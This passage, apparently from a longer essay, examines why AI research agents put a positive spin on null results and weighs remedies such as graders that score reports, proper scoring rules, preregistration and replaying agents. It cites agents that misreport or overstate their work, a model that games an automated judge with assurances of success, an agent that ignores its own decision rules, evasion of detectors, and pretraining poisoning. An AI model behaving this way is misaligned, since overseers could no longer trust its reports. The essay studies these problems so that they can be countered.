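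Other studies also find that traces of pretraining text survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, altered 0.1% of the pretraining text to plant four kinds of unwanted behaviour, and three of them measurably persisted through post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that about nine-tenths of the statistical trace left by particular documents survived a full post-training recipe that included reinforcement learning. However, that trace shows whether a model has seen a document and doesn't measure how the model behaves.

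These results make it plausible that a skewed literature still affects models after post-training. They don't apply directly to publication bias, because most of the added text was concentrated and artificial. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each test scenario in one set of questions, whereas null results are scattered across real papers on every subject. Their extra bad examples also had no effect on questions they had generated no documents for. Even for simple facts, *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding relevant documents does not guarantee that a model learns the fact, and removing them does not always stop the model from learning it.

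### Varying the share of null results

To run the equivalent experiment for publication bias, researchers would train matched models on corpora that differ only in their share of null results, give the models the same post-training and have them write up identical data. Those corpora would be difficult to build. Published null results come disproportionately from replications and Registered Reports, so adding more of them would also change the topics and style. Researchers could instead rewrite ordinary papers so that the same studies report null results, but they would probably use a language model to do it, which could introduce its own framing.

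Changing only the share of null results would not isolate the effect of spin. If authors describe half of the added null results as promising, the model trains on more spin as well as more null results. Four corpora would separate the two effects by combining few or many null results with plain or flattering descriptions of them. If the earlier analysis is right, the share should matter most when the data are ambiguous, while the descriptions should matter even when the data are clear.

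The researchers should test every model before and after post-training. The tests should include successful trials, to check that a model with many null results in its corpus doesn't describe those too negatively. The researchers could also train each model with two kinds of grader, one that rewards accurate reports and one that rewards reports that make the results look successful. They could then compare the effects of text and rewards on the same scale.

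That scale should be odds, because percentages can make a lasting effect look as if it has faded. In the earlier example of reward training, one model went from spinning 60% of failed trials to 92%, and the other went from 20% to 65%. The gap shrank from 40 points to 27, but the first model's odds of spinning were still about six times the second's.

Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% spin would take roughly 390 write-ups from each model, which requires little compute. Training would require much more, because any two runs can differ by chance and each corpus would therefore need several. Tice and colleagues put one of their runs at about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so three runs for each of four corpora would take about 240,000 hours before any post-training.

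The experiment may need less compute if null results are added only at the end of pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples had been there throughout. Judging by the number of tokens, that last step would take only a few dozen chip-hours. But it would test only whether adding null results late can change a model already trained on the ordinary literature. Even if it had no effect, the literature could still have caused the optimistic tilt.

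## Which remedies does each account recommend, and which have been tested?

Journals, developers and research groups can try to reduce positive-result framing before anyone settles what causes it. People who blame the literature would change what models read, while those who blame rewards would change how graders score reports. Checks on the analysis itself don't depend on either explanation. The best-tested remedies improve a model's predictions or an agent's p-values, which is different from changing how it words a null result.

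A warning in the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, but it has worked poorly when tested. Ho and colleagues' strict prompt made models reject sound research proposals along with weak ones, and Cho and Koshiyama's warning lowered GPT-5.4's estimates only slightly.

### Records of what failed

Chauhan proposes a database of null results that AI systems could search and train on. Each record would include the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, source and a link to any preregistration. Chauhan illustrates the need for it with ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. Early papers supported the idea, but a large preregistered replication by many laboratories found little evidence of the effect. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion without inventing any facts.

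Records in this form leave little room for spin. The sleep-app entry would give only a difference of 4 minutes and an interval from −9 to 17. But a model that imitates its training text would mainly learn from such records how to write database records, and might still write discussion sections the way journals do. The records would probably help more if people also wrote plain discussions of the same results.

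Lee suggests sorting failures into type A, where the method was flawed, type B, where a sound experiment found no effect, and type C, where nobody can tell which happened. Lee considers type B almost always informative, but type A only when the mistake is common enough for a warning to help others. Lee also thinks a large volume of uncurated failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them. Sorting failures will take judgement. For example, the sleep trial had a reasonable design, but its interval includes a useful gain, so one reader might call it B and another C.

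Lee proposes an experiment to test whether records of failures help models predict the outcomes of clinical trials. The models would make predictions under five conditions: with no extra material, with related successes, with related failures, with both, and with both plus an analysis of why the failures occurred. Lee expects successes alone to make predictions worse and the last condition to improve them most.

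The idea is plausible, since Gupta and colleagues found that example coin flips shifted base models' predictions more than a stated probability did. However, the "both" condition could supply more records than either kind alone, and the classified version supplies more information about each failure. Either difference could improve predictions without correcting any bias. Using equal numbers of records would remove only the first difference. The experiment also wouldn't test write-ups.

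### A test with failed chemical reactions

Data on failed reactions have improved a language model that predicts the products of chemical reactions. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on US patents, which mostly describe reactions that worked, and compared two ways to improve it. One was fine-tuning the model to reproduce the products of successful reactions. The other was reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a classifier trained to tell successful reactions from failed ones.

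| Data available | Correct after fine-tuning | Correct after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve on the starting model, while using the failures added nearly four percentage points. That gain varied across the five data splits, one of which gave a poor result. With 220 successes, fine-tuning was clearly better. On a second dataset, from laboratory screening, reinforcement learning had a small advantage whether successes were scarce or plentiful.

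Failures were therefore most clearly useful when successes were scarce. In the scientific literature, null results are scarce instead, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how adding more of them would affect a general model.

Lee cites the study by Toniato and colleagues as early evidence for adding failures to training data. But the study measured accuracy only on reactions that had succeeded, so it didn't test whether adding failures corrects an optimistic bias. The model also learned from failures through a reward, not by imitating text about them, so the result supports improving how outputs are scored as much as it supports improving the corpus.

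Better prediction would also not necessarily lead to plainer write-ups. The chemistry model outputs a molecule and does not describe disappointing results. Failure data can improve a model's judgement of whether a study succeeded, but spin is a matter of wording. Researchers who spin a failed trial have usually analysed the data themselves and know that the trial missed its primary endpoint.

### Why more spun nulls would not help

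Suppose journals printed many more null results, but authors kept describing most of them as promising. The two writers in the earlier Bayes example roughly illustrate what a model would learn. Given ambiguous data, one was 89% sure of a positive result, and the other, who had seen many more nulls, was 21% sure. Assume a model writes favourably about every result it classifies as positive, and about either 60% or 10% of those it classifies as null.

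| Nulls in the training text | Favourable write-ups when data are ambiguous | Favourable write-ups when the null is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Few, 60% of them spun | 96% | 60% |
| Many, 60% of them spun | 68% | 60% |
| Few, 10% of them spun | 90% | 10% |
| Many, 10% of them spun | 29% | 10% |

Publishing more null results helps only with the ambiguous data, while plainer wording helps mainly with the clear failures. The percentages are invented, but the pattern illustrates why a campaign to publish null results also needs rules about wording. Without such rules, the campaign could add more examples of null results with a positive spin, which could make it easier for a model to learn to associate failed trials with hopeful phrases.

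### Disclosure and Registered Reports

Chauhan also wants venues to require a "training corpus card" with AI-assisted papers. The card would list the AI system's sources, how it filters retracted papers, its knowledge cutoff and whether its own reports can re-enter its index. It would also report null-result coverage, the share of indexed empirical claims with a negative, null or failed outcome. In Chauhan's example card, for an imaginary chemistry system, this share is 8%.

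A reader can't tell from that figure whether 8% is low. It might be about right in a field that mostly tests true ideas but far too low in one where nine experiments in ten fail. The figure also doesn't separate plainly reported nulls from those spun as positive. Disclosure would still help researchers, who can't compare a model's framing with the share of nulls in its training text because they don't know that share.

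Another proposal is a retraction score, equal to 1 minus the share of a system's supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. A study cited by Chauhan documents the problem this addresses. ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, and none mentioned the concerns. But few papers are retracted, so a system that cites broadly may score about 0.998 without any effort to avoid them, and a paper with a perfect score can still present its own null result too favorably.

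If more journals used Registered Reports, fewer null results would be missing from future training text. A developer could also ask a model to write in that format today, but this would fail if the model copied only the headings, or if it had learned to put a positive spin on null results even when it recognised them.

A research pipeline could go further and copy the procedure by having an automated reviewer accept or reject the question and method before the agent ran anything. The pipeline would then publish the results regardless of what they were. Since the score would already be final, presenting the results more favorably could not raise it. This would remove one reward for spin, although a model might still spin results if it had learned to do so in training.

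### Scoring the report separately from the work

If rewards are at fault, the remedy is to score an honest report of a failure higher than a spun report of the same failure. Scoring the honest report as highly as a success isn't enough if the spun report scores equally well, because equal rewards would leave the odds of spin unchanged. In the earlier example, giving honest reports 0.5 more reward cut spin from 60% to 17%.

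Smyth and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often gives a whole attempt one reward at the end, so a misleading report can be reinforced just because it came with good work. As tasks get harder, finishing them takes more effort, but claiming to have finished still takes little.

Checking an agent's work doesn't reveal whether its report of that work is accurate. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done." They propose giving a grader the same record of work with three reports: one that overstates, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. Only the score for the report should differ, while the score for the task should stay the same.

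The hedged version is there because a grader that only punished false claims would train models to say as little as possible. One agent said it had added an explanatory label to seven parts of a page, but for one of them it had only imported the code. An accurate correction keeps the claim about the six labels it added and says that the seventh is missing. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done.

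Yang and colleagues built a detector that could supply the report score. It uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record of what the agent did. On 419 reports, its macro-F1, which counts both false alarms and missed cases, was 93%. This was about 13 points higher than when the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers did not train an agent on the detector's scores, and they warn that doing so might teach agents to evade it.

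Penalizing the spin that a detector catches can increase the spin that it misses. Suppose a model writes 40% honest reports, 48% spun reports that the detector catches and 12% spun reports in a style that it misses. With a penalty of 0.5 and the earlier settings, training cuts total spin from 60% to about 32%. But the missed style grows from 12% to 21% of all reports, and a harsher penalty would push it towards 23%. This assumes that the model finds no new ways to evade detection. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which a model trained to simulate software environments inserted assurances of success into its predictions. An automated judge gave it higher scores, although its accuracy had not improved.

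Spin is harder to detect than false claims about code, because a phrase like "an encouraging trend" rarely contradicts anything in the log. Developers training a model to write scientific reports could therefore withhold all reward unless the conclusion states the result for the main outcome chosen in advance. Checking for that statement is much easier than judging a paragraph's tone, though a model could include it and still spin the rest of the report.

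Suitable material for this kind of training is starting to become available. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a task on honestly reporting test results, in which the easy way to look finished violates a requirement that appears only in the record. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) provides 100 simulated failures, such as a missing attachment or a denied permission, for testing what agents report afterwards. Some requests are neutral, while others press for an answer or ask the agent to conceal the failure. Because the neutral and pressured requests involve different failures, a difference in honesty wouldn't show that pressure was the cause. A version for science would use failed trials and ask the agent to write a discussion section.

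### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Another way to reward honesty is to have a model state a probability and score it against what happened. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding only right answers encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. A proper scoring rule instead gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability, and a strictly proper rule gives every other answer a worse average score.

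One such rule gives a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis turns out true and 0 if not. For a hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true, the average rewards are:

- State 30%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.79
- State 90%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.43

Igoe and colleagues used this reward to train Ibis0, a set of models based on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, on EDB-Bio, their benchmark of biological hypotheses. One version gives a probability immediately, and another reasons in text first. The third is a classifier. They replaced the model's word-producing part with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with a different proper scoring rule.

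The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, against 0.25 for a constant guess of 50%. All three versions beat the constant guess in each of the benchmark's three areas of biology. The classifier ranked hypotheses better than the two versions that produce text, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. Before training, the version that answers at once changed its probabilities by about eight times as much as the evidence justified, and after training the changes were close to the right size.

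The untrained models gave probabilities that were too low on average, so this training made them more confident. A proper scoring rule corrects errors in either direction, which makes it safer than telling a model to be sceptical. But when Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 70% of its performance on drug experiments and only 26% on genetic associations. Its probabilities were still on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. Half the hypotheses in each area were true, which may be why the scale transferred at all.

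The outcomes used for scoring also have to be unbiased. If θ recorded whether a published psychology paper reported a positive result, a model would earn the best score by predicting success about 96% of the time, and so would learn publication bias. Large screening datasets avoid much of this problem.

A model that chooses its own answers could also earn a perfect calibration score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore describes a reward for both correctness and calibration. Such combined rewards also need careful design, because *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit some of them on practical datasets. The Ibis0 models could not choose easy claims because the benchmark fixed the hypotheses. A research agent chooses what to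 claim, so it might learn to make safe, dull claims.

A model that gives honest probabilities can still write misleading prose. The best Ibis0 model writes no text, and a model that does could put the app's chance of working at 20% and still call the trend encouraging. One way to tie the prose to the probabilities would be to show the model's write-up to a reader who has not seen the data, ask for the chance that a larger trial would succeed, and score the write-up by the accuracy of that answer. Spin that misled the reader would lower the score. This would require follow-up trials with known results, as well as readers the model had not learned to manipulate.

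### Fixing the analysis in advance

Whatever causes the framing, an agent has fewer ways to present a result as positive if someone has already fixed the main outcome, the analysis and what counts as success. But the agent may ignore the plan. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code seems to have written several decision rules and then not applied them. It would be safer for a separate program to apply the rule and insert the verdict into the report.

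Preregistration is also weaker when researchers can rerun the analysis before registering it. They could try twenty prompts on existing data, then register one that gives a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for studies that use a language model to label data. Researchers finalize their procedure on current models and register it along with a list of eligible future models. They then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune their prompts to that model before registering.

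Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where the correct answer was no effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days to see whether the second day had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 ways to set up the task, such as different prompts, on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next release in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared on the next model.

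The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would reach that threshold in about 31% of attempts, so roughly 69% of such chance results would disappear on a second attempt anyway. The review task is better evidence because the true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. Protection remained at 50% or more when the eligible models all came from one developer.

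The method is meant to stop someone from exploiting one model's quirks. If many models had learned the same positive framing from the same journals, the next model would probably have it too.

### Looking for disconfirming evidence first

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that an agent should try to refute a claim before building a narrative around it. Serious attempts at refutation used to take researchers a lot of time, but if an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can also produce the checks most likely to overturn it. They want each claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, and they suggest that journals require runnable code so that reviewers can use their own agents to try to refute the main result.

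To show how easily agents can support either side, they gave two agents the same American health survey. One had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and the other to find no connection. Each succeeded. But the two agents reported their results in different units, and converting them to the same units makes the conflict much smaller:

| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval |
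|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The agent told to find nothing produced a less precise analysis, and its interval includes the other agent's estimate. Imprecision makes a null result more likely, so this null result is not evidence against the association. Treating every non-significant result as a refutation can therefore make an adversarial check misleading too.

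Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and combines their results as e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. Under suitable conditions, an agent can multiply the e-values from successive tests and stop once the product reaches 20, and the chance of a false positive stays at or below 5% however many tests it runs. POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it works only with existing databases, so it can't run a new experiment to settle a dispute, and a bias in the data would affect all its tests.

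The search also has to come early enough to change the conclusion. Many of the agents that Fei and colleagues audited found a serious flaw in their own work but left the headline unchanged.

### Replaying the agent to correct its p-values

When nobody fixed the analysis in advance, it may still be possible to correct the p-value afterwards. Gunsilius and colleagues do this with the same reruns that they use to estimate the selection multiplier:

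1. Save the code and the p-value, u, from the agent's original run.
2. Draw many random subsamples, for example a tenth of the participants each, without repeating anyone. Run the saved code on each subsample, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as u.
3. Start the agent afresh on some subsamples from each group, with the original request. After it commits to an analysis, ask whether that analysis matches the original one.
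4. Let a be the share of matches where the original analysis looked at least as good as before, and b the share where it looked worse. The corrected p-value is u × a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b).

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. In the study of immigration and support for welfare, the correction raised GPT-6-Luna's p-value from 0.0123 to about 0.030. The result remained significant after the researchers allowed for the limited number of replays.

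In the simulated trials of a useless job programme, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98.0% to 5.1%. On real data with a shuffled or imaginary treatment, it reduced the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%. The agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests themselves, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

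Some of the reduction comes from the researchers' cautious choice to count a result as non-significant when no replay chose the original analysis again, because they then couldn't calculate a correction. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials. The rule is reasonable when every effect is false, but it can also discard real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the replay test 49%. With a gain of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

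Replays also take a long time. The larger simulation used 640 for each analysis, and choosing an analysis could take an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code. The method assumes that the agent chooses in much the same way on small samples as on large ones, that participants are independent of one another and that nobody revises the request after seeing results. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". They recommend having a stronger model check the matches if the agent is weak.

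The correction changes only the p-value. An agent that received a corrected value of 0.30 could still call the finding promising.

### What if the diagnosis is wrong?

Corpus remedies would do little to reduce spin in write-ups if rewards were the main cause. Even if years of reform cut the share of failed trials that a base model spins from 60% to 20%, the spin-friendly grader in the earlier example would raise it to 65%. If base models had never spun results, improving their training text would not reduce spin at all.

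Rewarding honest reports is a safer remedy because it makes spin less likely whether the model learned it from journals or from an earlier round of training. Under the corpus-imitation account, the main risk is that the grader is also a language model and shares the literature's bias toward positive results. People can reduce that risk by writing rules that a program can check, such as a requirement that the conclusion report the main outcome.

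A database of null results would be worth building even if it had no effect on models' prose, because human researchers and AI agents could search it to avoid repeating failed experiments. Proper scoring rules are useful under both accounts for similar reasons, as long as the training outcomes include failures.

The checks on the analysis apply whichever account is right, but they suit different kinds of work. Replaying an agent makes sense for an important exploratory finding. For an ordinary trial, such as the sleep app trial, choosing the main outcome and decision rule in advance takes less work and avoids the loss of statistical power. A separate program can then write the first sentence of the conclusion, with the difference and its confidence interval, before the agent adds anything about morning alertness.
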